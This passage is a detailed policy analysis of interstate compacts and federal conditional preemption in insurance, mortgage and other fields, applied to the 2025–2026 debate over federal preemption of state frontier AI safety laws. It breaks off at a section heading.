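In October 2006, Congress authorised the District of Columbia to join a compact "for the purpose of establishing uniform insurance product regulations" and to delegate the necessary power to a joint commission. A governance review brought this law to the Insurance Compact's attention in 2020. In 2022, the Compact adopted a position statement that Congress had implicitly consented to the compact by passing the law. State legislators who specialise in insurance backed this view in NCOIL's *Resolution in Support of Position Statement Recognizing Congressional Consent*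 (2022).

The argument is plausible, but the commission cannot settle it by adopting a statement. *Virginia v. Tennessee* establishes that consent can be implied, but Field relied on many years of acts by Congress and doubted that a single act would be conclusive. The 2006 law is a single act, and it authorises only the District to join. However, it deals directly with a compact on this subject and with the delegation of power, so it shows Congress's intentions more clearly than drawing district lines did.

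The commission also took the safer step of amending its standards in December 2022 to require a shorter suicide exclusion wherever state law does. The Insurance Compact's *Individual Term Life Insurance Policy Standards*, for example, includes this requirement. The amendment removed the conflict with Colorado's statute by giving up uniformity on the length of the exclusion. The commission's governance committee recommended postponing discussion of other conflicts with state laws.

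### Two tax agreements that failed

Surplus lines insurance is sold by insurers that the customer's state has not licensed, and one policy may cover property in several states. In the Nonadmitted and Reinsurance Reform Act of 2010, which took effect in 2011, Congress allowed only the customer's home state to tax such a policy unless the states agreed to share the tax revenue (Insurance Journal, 2011).

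States then split between two plans. Legislators' organisations backed the Surplus Lines Insurance Multi-State Compliance Compact, or SLIMPACT, which would have created a rulemaking commission. The NAIC backed the Nonadmitted Insurance Multi-State Agreement, or NIMA, which focused on dividing the tax. According to the NAIC, most insurance regulators thought SLIMPACT went too far because its commission could have preempted state laws in ways the federal act did not require.

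Neither plan attracted enough states. By 2013, nine had signed up to SLIMPACT, too few for it to take effect (Leader's Edge, 2013). NIMA began work, but its membership fell from twelve to five (JD Supra, 2016). After Florida and Louisiana withdrew, NIMA decided unanimously in May 2016 to dissolve.

The main obstacle was the tax revenue that some states could lose. Suppose a New York company owes $100,000 in tax on a policy, and 60 percent of the insured property is in other states. New York keeps the full $100,000 if it stays out of a sharing agreement. If it joins and the states divide the tax by the location of the property, it keeps $40,000 and would have to make up the other $60,000 from its share of the tax on policies bought elsewhere. A state that is home to many large companies can easily lose revenue under such an agreement.

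New York declined to join either plan (PropertyCasualty360, *Large States Avoidance of SLIMPACT May Doom Compact*, 2011). By January 2012, California, Texas and Illinois had also passed laws or rules that did not provide for sharing the tax (PropertyCasualty360, 2012). The remaining states had less tax to share and still had to run a complicated system for dividing it. Industry did not push for a deal either. The surplus lines trade association preferred no tax-sharing plan to two competing ones (PropertyCasualty360, *NAPSLO No NRRA Tax Sharing Plan Is Better Than Two Competing Approaches*, 2012).

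Ballotpedia's *Nonadmitted Insurance Interstate Agreement* records that NIMA had congressional consent. That consent did not solve this problem. It can give a compact legal authority, but states still need a reason to join and stay.

### What a frontier AI compact would need

No state bill or published plan appears to propose an interstate compact on frontier AI. The closest match in name, The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses "compact" to mean a division of labour between the federal government and the states. States could still draw on the insurance and tax compacts to design an interstate compact for frontier AI.

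A compact would benefit AI companies less than the Insurance Compact benefits insurers. The Insurance Compact replaces dozens of approvals with one, while the frontier AI laws do not require a state's approval before a developer releases a model. A compact would save developers some duplicate reports, registrations and risk summaries, and perhaps duplicate audits if more states require them.

As with a uniform act, three states would be enough to start a compact, provided that one was California. Waiting for 26 states would only cause delay, but starting without California would leave developers with at least two systems. California and New York have not joined the Insurance Compact, which is a bad sign, since large states with their own expert staff may gain little from a shared office. If the three members were California, New York and Illinois, a two-thirds voting rule would let the other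 two outvote California, so California would probably insist on unanimity.

The commission could write rules that set a common incident report form, define when the reporting period begins and choose a file format for risk summaries. Under *Wertz*, it could not change what a statute requires. If it imposed the 72-hour reporting deadline on everyone, a California court that followed *Wertz* would strike down the rule for trying to override that state's fifteen-day limit.

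The legislatures could avoid this by writing the common deadline into the compact, so that they, rather than the commission, made the change. They could also amend their laws to set a maximum period and let the commission choose a shorter one under stated criteria. That would resemble the liquor rules that Colorado's justices accepted. Courts in California, New York and Illinois need not follow Colorado, but a compact drafted to satisfy *Wertz* would be safer in all three.

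Advisory rules, like those of the Multistate Tax Commission, would carry the least legal risk. Each state's agency would decide whether to adopt them, though the California and Illinois legislatures would first have to give their agencies the rulemaking power that New York's office has. Advisory rules would also provide less certainty, because any agency could change or reject them.

If Congress consented, the compact would become federal law, which would remove most of the delegation problem. But Congress could attach conditions, such as a limit on what member states may require of developers.

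An insurer can sell a different policy in a state that opts out of a compact rule. But if a state opted out to set a stricter testing rule for AI, a developer that serves one model nationwide might have to follow that rule everywhere. If the state opted out to be more lenient, the developer would still have to satisfy the other members. Opt-outs would therefore work better for paperwork rules than for testing rules. Under *Wertz*, an opt-out would not make an unlawful delegation lawful, but delaying each rule until every legislature had met would at least give legislators a real chance to object.

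The compact should also set a notice period for leaving. In 2023 the Supreme Court let New Jersey quit a compact with New York over New York's objection, because the text did not address withdrawal.

The Insurance Compact runs on company fees, but it borrowed from the NAIC until 2012 and did not earn enough to trigger repayment until 2019. Its expenses in 2025 were $3.6 million. If five large AI developers split that amount equally, each would pay about $730,000 a year, or 0.15 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold. They could afford this, but an AI commission would depend far more on each of its five payers than the Insurance Compact does on each of its 291. The fees should therefore be compulsory. The compact itself should set the formula, because courts may treat a fee created by the commission as a tax that only legislatures can impose.

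Incident reports may need to stay confidential because they can describe unfixed security flaws. One state's public-records exemption for these reports does not automatically protect copies held by another state or a joint commission. The Multistate Tax Compact dealt with this by having the requesting state's law govern disclosure of audit results. An AI compact could go further and bind every member and the commission to the same confidentiality rule.

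Insurers have raised similar concerns about a new pilot programme at the Insurance Compact, in which regulators from several states discuss a planned product with the company before it files anything. AI developers might find joint discussions of unreleased models equally useful, but they would be unlikely to share much without clear limits on who could see the material.

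## Federal deadlines and conditions that pushed states to align

The surplus lines agreements failed because many states had little reason to join. In other fields, Congress has given states a reason to align their laws, either by threatening to displace those laws if they didn't or by exempting only the states that adopted a specified text. Lawyers call this conditional preemption. The Supreme Court confirmed in *New York v. United States* (1992) that Congress can let states choose between regulating to a federal standard and having federal law displace their own.

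| Federal measure | Condition | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, 1999 (insurance agents) | A majority of states align their licensing, or a national body forms | November 2002 | 35 jurisdictions at first, 47 by 2009 |
| SAFE Act, 2008 (mortgage licensing) | Each state meets a federal minimum, or a federal agency issues licences there | One year in most states | 48 states and the District of Columbia by August 2009, then all |
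| US–EU agreement, 2017 (reinsurance) | Each state drops certain collateral rules, or federal law overrides them | 1 September 2022 | All 56 jurisdictions by 22 September 2022 |
| E-SIGN Act, 2000 (electronic signatures) | A state can replace the federal rule by enacting the official uniform act | None | Nearly every state |
| Clean Air Act, section 177 (vehicle emissions) | A state can depart from federal standards only by copying California's | Two years before the model year | At least ten states |

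### Insurance agents and the majority test

An agent who sold insurance in several states needed a licence from each, and the states used different forms and requirements. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act gave the states three years from 12 November 1999 to fix this. If fewer than 29 jurisdictions (a majority of the states, the District of Columbia and the territories) had enacted uniform or reciprocal licensing laws by then, a nonprofit National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers (NARAB) would form. Its members could get a licence in any state by paying the fees.

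Congress included fallbacks in case state regulators obstructed NARAB. Under the U.S. Code (2012), the NAIC would appoint NARAB's board. If it failed to within two years, the seats would go to the regulators of the seven states with the largest commercial insurance markets. If too few of them accepted, NARAB would go ahead without NAIC oversight.

The NAIC chose reciprocity, the easier option, and left uniformity for later. Under reciprocity, a state licenses an out-of-state agent who shows a valid home licence, submits the home state's application and pays a fee. The NAIC adopted a model act in February 2000, and Insurance Journal reported that 25 legislatures had passed reciprocal laws by June 2001. According to the NAIC (2023), it found 35 jurisdictions in compliance, so NARAB did not form.

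PropertyCasualty360's *Agency Licensing Reform Battle Is Far From Complete* (2002) argued that the states had met the letter of the act but not its spirit, because California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, with nearly 30 percent of the market, had not acted. By March 2009 the NAIC had certified 47 jurisdictions, but not California, Florida, New York or Washington, according to GAO's *Insurance Reciprocity And Uniformity* (2009).

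Some states had a legitimate reason to resist. Only 17 checked applicants' fingerprints against national criminal records, and some of those did not want to accept agents whom other states had vetted less carefully. Certified states did not always reciprocate either. *Insurance Agent Licensing* (Webel 2013) cites an agents' representative who told Congress in 2008 that states still imposed extra conditions on agents from other states. When the NAIC applied more detailed criteria in 2011, its working group recommended only 40 jurisdictions for certification.

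The threat remained in force, because NARAB would form if the number of compliant states fell below a majority and stayed there for two years. But with 40 jurisdictions already complying, no single state risked triggering NARAB's formation by staying out or falling out of compliance.

In January 2015 Congress created NARAB regardless of what the states did. That has not worked well either. The law takes effect only once the president has appointed, and the Senate has confirmed, a 13-member board. President Obama's nominees never got a committee vote, and NAIFA, a trade association that had lobbied for the law, complained in *Nine Years and Counting* that the Trump and Biden administrations had sent no nominees. NAIC's *Producer Licensing* (2025) still described several large states as not fully reciprocal.

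By December 2008 every state, including those that refused full reciprocity, used the NAIC's standard application for agents from other states.

### Mortgage licences and the federal backup

Congress passed the SAFE Act in July 2008, during the foreclosure crisis. It gave states one year to license mortgage loan originators, the people who take applications and negotiate loan terms. States whose legislatures met only every other year had two years. Each state had to meet federal minimum standards for the licences and join a shared licensing database.

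If a state failed to pass a compliant law, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) would set up a licensing system for that state. HUD's final rule, *SAFE Mortgage Licensing Act* (2011), explains that loan originators there would have to meet HUD's requirements as well as any state requirements, and that a HUD licence would be valid only in that state. A legislature that did nothing would therefore burden its local industry, however many other states complied. HUD also reviewed a model law written by two associations of state regulators and presumed that any state following it had complied, which reduced the risk of a state getting its law wrong.

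By 8 August 2009, 48 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the SAFE Act, according to National Mortgage News' *SAFE Act Adopted in 48 States*. The remaining two, California and Minnesota, later complied. Hawaii became the fiftieth state to join the NMLS database in October 2010, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Hawaii Becomes the Last State to Join the NMLS* (2010).

State regulators had a voluntary system working before Congress made it universal. Cooper reports in *NMLS At 15 Years* that they wrote common application forms between 2003 and 2006 and launched the database in January 2008. Cooper ran the regulators' association and had reason to praise it, but the dates support the account.

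The act set a minimum, so state requirements could still differ. Many applicants had to pass a separate exam for each state until the regulators introduced a uniform test. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CSBS Uniform Test Becomes the National Standard* (2018), all fifty states had adopted that test by August 2018, five years after its introduction. States took far longer to adopt the test than to pass the licensing laws.

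### Reinsurance collateral

Reinsurers sell insurance to insurance companies. State rules traditionally let an American insurer take full credit for coverage bought from a foreign reinsurer only if the reinsurer held collateral in the United States. In September 2017 the United States signed an agreement with the European Union that required states to drop this collateral requirement for qualifying reinsurers, and signed a similar one with the United Kingdom in December 2018. NCOIL, the association of state insurance legislators, opposed the collateral terms.

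The Federal Insurance Office, part of the Treasury, had to start reviewing state laws by 1 March 2021. It would begin with the states whose insurers passed the most business to reinsurers, and finish any preemption decisions by 1 September 2022, according to JD Supra's *New York joins the roster of states*. The NAIC revised its model law and regulation in June 2019. Two years later, 39 jurisdictions had adopted the law but only 13 had adopted the regulation, according to the NAIC's *Credit for Reinsurance Model Brief* (2021). By 22 September 2022, all 56 jurisdictions had adopted what they needed to avoid preemption, the NAIC reports.

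Legislators knew about the threat of federal preemption, which Hawaii's *Act 28* (2022) gives as the consequence of failing to adopt the changes. But according to the law firm Mayer Brown, the NAIC models also became an accreditation standard on 1 September 2022. States faced two penalties on the same day, so this case cannot show how well the threat of preemption would have worked alone.

The threat of federal preemption seems to have mattered in New York. The NAIC had approved Bermuda, Japan and Switzerland, so their reinsurers could qualify for treatment similar to that of EU and UK reinsurers. New York's rule at first left out all three, which it could do without risking preemption because the agreements with the EU and the UK did not cover them.

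### Rewards for exact copies

The E-SIGN Act of June 2000 made electronic signatures and contracts valid across the country. Under the U.S. Code, a state can replace the main federal rule by enacting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act "as approved and recommended for enactment" in 1999. A state can also write its own procedures if they are consistent with the federal act and favour no particular technology.

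A state that did nothing faced a mild penalty, because it stayed under a federal rule with much the same content. Nearly every state enacted the uniform act anyway, though New York kept its own statute. The act had begun to spread before E-SIGN passed, so the federal law probably did more to discourage states from changing the wording than to persuade them to adopt the act. It did not prevent all changes. California had enacted an altered version in 1999, and no agency certifies which versions qualify, so a company that doubts whether a state's version does has to ask a court.

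Section 177 of the Clean Air Act, added in 1977, is stricter. It allows other states to adopt the California vehicle standards for which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has granted a waiver of federal preemption. Their standards must be identical to California's, and they cannot take any action that would force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle" that differs from both the federal and California versions. A state that changes the text loses the power to enforce it, so Section 177 is the best guarantee of identical wording among the five cases.

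Every state that copies California's standards also depends on California's waiver. In May 2025 Congress voted to disapprove three waivers under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent agency rules. California and ten other states that had adopted one or more of the standards sued on the day President Trump signed the resolutions, according to the Climate Litigation Database (2025). They argue that Congress could not use the Act because waivers are not rules. If they lose, the copying states lose the standards along with California. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the EPA planned to send Congress four more waivers in June 2026. The EPA objected that the waivers let California and the copying states supplant its authority. California has brought a separate challenge, which Climate Litigation Database's *California v. EPA* (2026) lists as pending.

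Frontier AI laws modelled on California's SB 53 do not depend on it for their legal force. If a court struck down SB 53 for a defect specific to California, the New York and Illinois laws would survive.

### Whether uniformity needs a federal threat

The Uniform Commercial Code shows that states can align without a federal deadline. Most legislatures adopted the Code in the late 1950s and 1960s because a shared code helped their own businesses, and Congress was not threatening to act. Federal action can also fail to produce agreement, as it did with the surplus lines tax, where a state could keep the tax by doing nothing.

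A federal threat can make states move faster and bring in those that would otherwise gain little from joining. The Uniform Commercial Code took fifteen years to spread from Pennsylvania to 49 states, while 48 states passed mortgage licensing laws in about one year. Some of that difference arose because a licensing statute is much shorter than a commercial code and because the foreclosure crisis added urgency.

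How Congress designs a threat seems to matter more than whether it makes one. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act set one test for the states as a group, so a large state could stay out without penalty, and it let the states' own association decide whether they had passed. The SAFE Act and the reinsurance agreement tested each state separately and gave a federal agency the power to act against it. Those two produced real changes in nearly every state's law, whereas much of the agent-licensing reciprocity under Gramm-Leach-Bliley existed in law but not in practice.

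Even a well-designed federal threat mostly changes state statutes, not how much states trust one another. Reciprocity broke down over fingerprint checks because some states did not trust others' vetting, and they had no reason to start trusting it when only a majority of states had to comply. States asked to accept one another's AI audits would probably have the same dispute.

A federal threat pushes states to align their AI laws only if aligning them would avert it. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would not have spared states that aligned, so it gave them no reason to do so.

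### What states can reproduce without Congress

States can copy the reciprocity clause from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which counted a state as reciprocal only if it accepted insurance agents from all the other reciprocal states. New York could, for example, accept an incident report prepared for Illinois once Illinois accepted New York's. Neither state would have to give up its own form before the other did.

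The clause should depend on where a developer files its report, not where it is based. In *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a Mississippi rule that shut out milk from states that would not accept Mississippi's. Federal law protects state insurance laws from such claims, but not state AI laws. A state would face less legal risk if it refused to recognise another state's reports and asked every developer to fill in its own form, but this would put little pressure on anyone because developers would only have one more form to complete.

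Legislatures can also pass laws that take effect only when enough other states have joined, as some compacts do. The Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, which simplifies sales tax for companies that sell across state lines, took effect in 2005. It first needed at least ten conforming states, with at least a fifth of the population of all states that have a sales tax. About two dozen states belong, but California, New York, Texas and Florida do not.

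A trigger can also leave a law dormant. Connecticut's 2013 law on labelling genetically modified food would take effect only after four other states, including a neighbour, had passed similar laws and the northeastern states among them had a combined population above 20 million. Maine also passed a conditional law. Too few states followed, and neither law had taken effect when Congress overrode Vermont's labelling law, which had no such condition.

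Triggers, which delay a law until other states pass it too, would suit changes to the existing frontier AI laws better than new safety duties. One large state's law already reaches every major developer, so waiting to impose a new safety test would gain little and leave the public unprotected in the meantime. A trigger would be more useful if California's Department of Technology recommended replacing the 10^26 threshold. California, New York and Illinois could each enact the same new definition, to take effect once all three had passed it. The old definition would stay in force until then, so developers would never face two at once. However, one slow legislature could delay a change that the other two thought urgent.

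The trigger should require identical wording for the shared definition, as section 177 does, to avoid the disputes that insurance regulators had over "substantially similar" laws. Automatically adopting California's future definitions would be riskier for New York and Illinois. The text would stay uniform, but California would be writing part of their law, and their courts might object, as Colorado's did to the Insurance Compact.

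States cannot reproduce the SAFE Act's backup regulator, because no group of states can displace another state's law or run a licensing system inside its borders. California, New York and Illinois, for example, could not stop Massachusetts from adding its own evaluations. But states could build a system for Congress to adopt later, as mortgage regulators did with their database. The *S.A.F.E. Mortgage Licensing Act of 2008* (U.S. Congress, 2008) "encouraged" states to establish a nationwide system through their regulators' associations, which had already launched one. States would not need federal permission to create a common form and filing site for AI incidents, and a future Congress could extend it to the rest of the country.

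## The attempt to preempt state AI laws, 2025–2026

From May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Congress had enacted none of their proposals by early December 2026. The first proposals would have displaced state laws without putting anything in their place, while later ones would have replaced the states' frontier rules with federal rules largely copied from them.

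### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Supporters made much the same argument about compliance costs that Thierer later made to a House subcommittee.

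The proposed moratorium would have blocked state laws on hiring software, chatbots and AI imitations of singers as well as frontier models, without setting federal rules in their place. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitation, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, but then withdrew her support.

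The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they knew they had lost.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to block the enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, because opponents would then have to vote against the whole bill to stop the measure. Trump backed the plan, and some Republicans proposed exempting state laws on child safety and fraud. Republican leaders dropped the plan in early December because they did not have enough support.

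*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* also reports that Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors and executives, had made Alex Bores the main target of its 2026 election spending. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed federal agencies to act. The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and created it on 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous and to set out how states with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission also had 90 days to explain when state rules that change a model's truthful output conflict with the federal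 ban on deception. The order also told the president's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The task force has to win in court, whether it argues that a state law burdens interstate commerce or that it conflicts with federal law. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that by October 2026 the test case was Colorado, rather than one of the three states with frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right that the order itself cannot do this, but an agency can displace state law, though only where Congress has given it the power to do so.

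### The White House framework

In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for a federal law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a plan to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. They would also still control where companies build data centres and how states themselves use AI in policing and schools.

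The White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This argument is better than the one for the moratorium because developers serve the same model nationwide. But the argument supports federal rules on development, and the White House was offering as few of those as possible.

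### Mythos and the case for a federal law

The administration's view of those rules changed within months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House had mostly dismissed national security worries about AI and dealt with the subject by trying to preempt state safety laws. In early June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme, headed by the National Security Agency, to test new frontier models for hacking ability. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Anthropic could not comply without withdrawing the model from everyone.

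The administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation. The federal government could now stop a release without clear rules or a hearing, which gave developers a reason to want a statute. Each of the three leading developers published a blueprint for one.

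### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill. Trahan had favoured more oversight of AI and wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to act. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the draft a true compromise that everyone hates.

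The draft would have put most of California's law into federal law, including its requirements for frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports. Developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

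The main addition was an audit requirement. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would require each large developer to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization within a year of enactment and every six months after that. These auditors would check compliance and judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the draft defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws requires anyone outside the company to make that judgment. The standard is loose, since a company that expects enormous benefits could use it to defend a large risk.

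#### What the draft would have preempted

The draft would have barred states for three years from having any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have enforced laws of general application and laws on what happens at or after deployment.

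Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, however, does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal rules. The office also expected the draft to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks.

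As worded, the clause might leave parts of the three frontier laws in force. It would clearly displace duties to set risk thresholds and test models before release, and therefore much of Illinois's audit. But a state could argue that its incident-reporting rule survives for released models, because those incidents happen after deployment. It could make a similar argument about transparency reports, which developers can publish at release. Whistleblower rules might also survive, because they govern how a company treats its employees.

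In-house use would have been even harder to classify. In most of the draft, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but the preemption section has its own definition, which doesn't mention a third party. A model used only by the developer's staff might therefore count as deployed, and states could continue to ask for summaries of its risks.

The clause could also have reached laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law, which would probably have survived if it governed how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but might not have if it required the company to train the model differently. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no precedent to follow. Bullock thought courts would probably read the phrase to cover more than the three frontier laws.

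#### The arguments over the draft

Bullock made the best case for a federal system. California lets a developer comply with a safety framework that contains little detail, and he cites the one from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which describes its safety practices only in general terms. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but has no power to write detailed rules for them, and companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both frameworks and auditors, and it would build expertise that the federal government may need at short notice. This depends on the department being willing to do the job, and Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

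Even so, Bullock judged the draft worse than no bill because its preemption was so broad. He would have accepted a "one-to-one" exchange, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents displaced only state rules on the same subjects.

Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" and argued that state legislators had protected families while Congress stalled. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The draft did not do so wherever it preempted a state law on a subject it did not regulate. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition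 from industry and labour groups as well.

### The FRONTIER Act narrows the exchange

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier sections over seven weeks and introduced them on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would displace state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States would keep their laws on children, state purchases of AI, and the companies and people who use AI models.

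This version would preempt most provisions of the three state laws, including the frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and Illinois's audit. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois would probably survive, because the bill doesn't regulate whistleblowing or list it among the preempted subjects. The summary is also ambiguous, because it describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" but names three laws that already exist. If a court took "new" literally, Illinois could keep its audit.

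The FRONTIER Act would also cover different companies. To count as large, a developer would need only $50 million in revenue, a tenth of the states' threshold, but must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A well-funded start-up with few customers would have to publish a framework for the first time. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending over the same period would no longer need one, because the Act would remove the state requirement without applying its own to that company.

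Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need a verification organization to assess their safety continuously. Other large developers would have an annual compliance audit.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or in-house use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the secretary made a fresh finding. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on that ground. It would replace improvised measures, such as the export controls on Fable 5, with a procedure that companies could challenge.

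The narrower preemption changed some minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft, now supports the bill, according to the Office of Lori Trahan. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws. The sponsors kept the industry's main argument. The Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says the bill would set a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state laws.

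ARI remained opposed. It pointed out that preemption would begin immediately, while a market of qualified auditors would take years to develop, and that the bill no longer limited preemption to three years. The bill's text supports the complaint about timing. The government would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and very large developers would not have to be assessed until a year after it licensed the first organization able to assess them. So the assessments might not begin for a year and a half or more after enactment, and if no suitable organization applied, they would never begin. Congress could easily fix this by delaying the preemption of state audit rules until the federal assessments were running.

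ARI would let a federal law preempt state rules on the same narrow subjects if the law met certain conditions. These include mandatory safety standards set by the government, an evaluation that models must pass before release, and a clear procedure for officials to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act meets only some of ARI's conditions. It includes an emergency procedure but would normally let the developer decide whether to release a model.

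The last action in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it.

### The Senate's draft

In September 2026 John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, were negotiating a bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

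The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published the text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell which ones. The senators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had cancelled a committee vote before the August recess but said another was possible.

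Cruz had moved far from the moratorium, which would have imposed no federal duties. The power to block releases would also bring back, at the federal level, something like the release ban that New York dropped from the RAISE Act.

### How the companies' positions moved

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government be exempt from state AI laws. By the summer of 2026, it was asking Massachusetts to adopt rules in line with Illinois's law. OpenAI still wanted a single set of rules but now thought the states could supply them, probably because Congress had twice failed to preempt state laws and the states had settled on a text that OpenAI could accept.

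Anthropic opposed the moratorium in 2025 and supported California's SB 53, but it has also asked for a federal transparency standard. It later asked that courts interpret preemption narrowly, which is consistent with its support for the stricter Massachusetts proposal that a broad federal law would displace.

The companies therefore disagree less about whether Congress should legislate than about what should happen to stricter state rules if it does. A state requirement for demanding safety tests adds little burden for a company that expects to meet them anyway, and it may burden competitors more. Anthropic's safety arguments may still be right, but it is hard to tell how much either side's position reflects principle and how much reflects commercial interest.

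### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but think the Democrats' win could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though any bill would still need Trump's signature. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly.

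A bill like the 2025 moratorium now has very little chance. A bill that combines federal duties with preemption, as the FRONTIER Act does, looks more plausible, because Democrats can insist on the duties and Trump can insist on preemption. Either side could also decide it prefers no law. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

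The table separates what had legal force in early December 2026 from what people had only proposed.

| Measure | State laws it would displace | Federal duties in exchange | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; agencies can sue states or withhold some grants | None | Signed, and binding on federal agencies |
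| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and others that impose "undue burdens" | A minimally burdensome national standard | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Frameworks, incident reports and audits every six months | Discussion draft, frontier sections since rewritten |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Referred to House committees |
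| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not settled in public | Duty of care and a power to block releases | No text published by mid-September |

The three state frontier laws therefore remained valid, though only California's had taken effect. Developers could not rely on any of the federal proposals as a reason to delay preparing.

### Whether the threat made states converge

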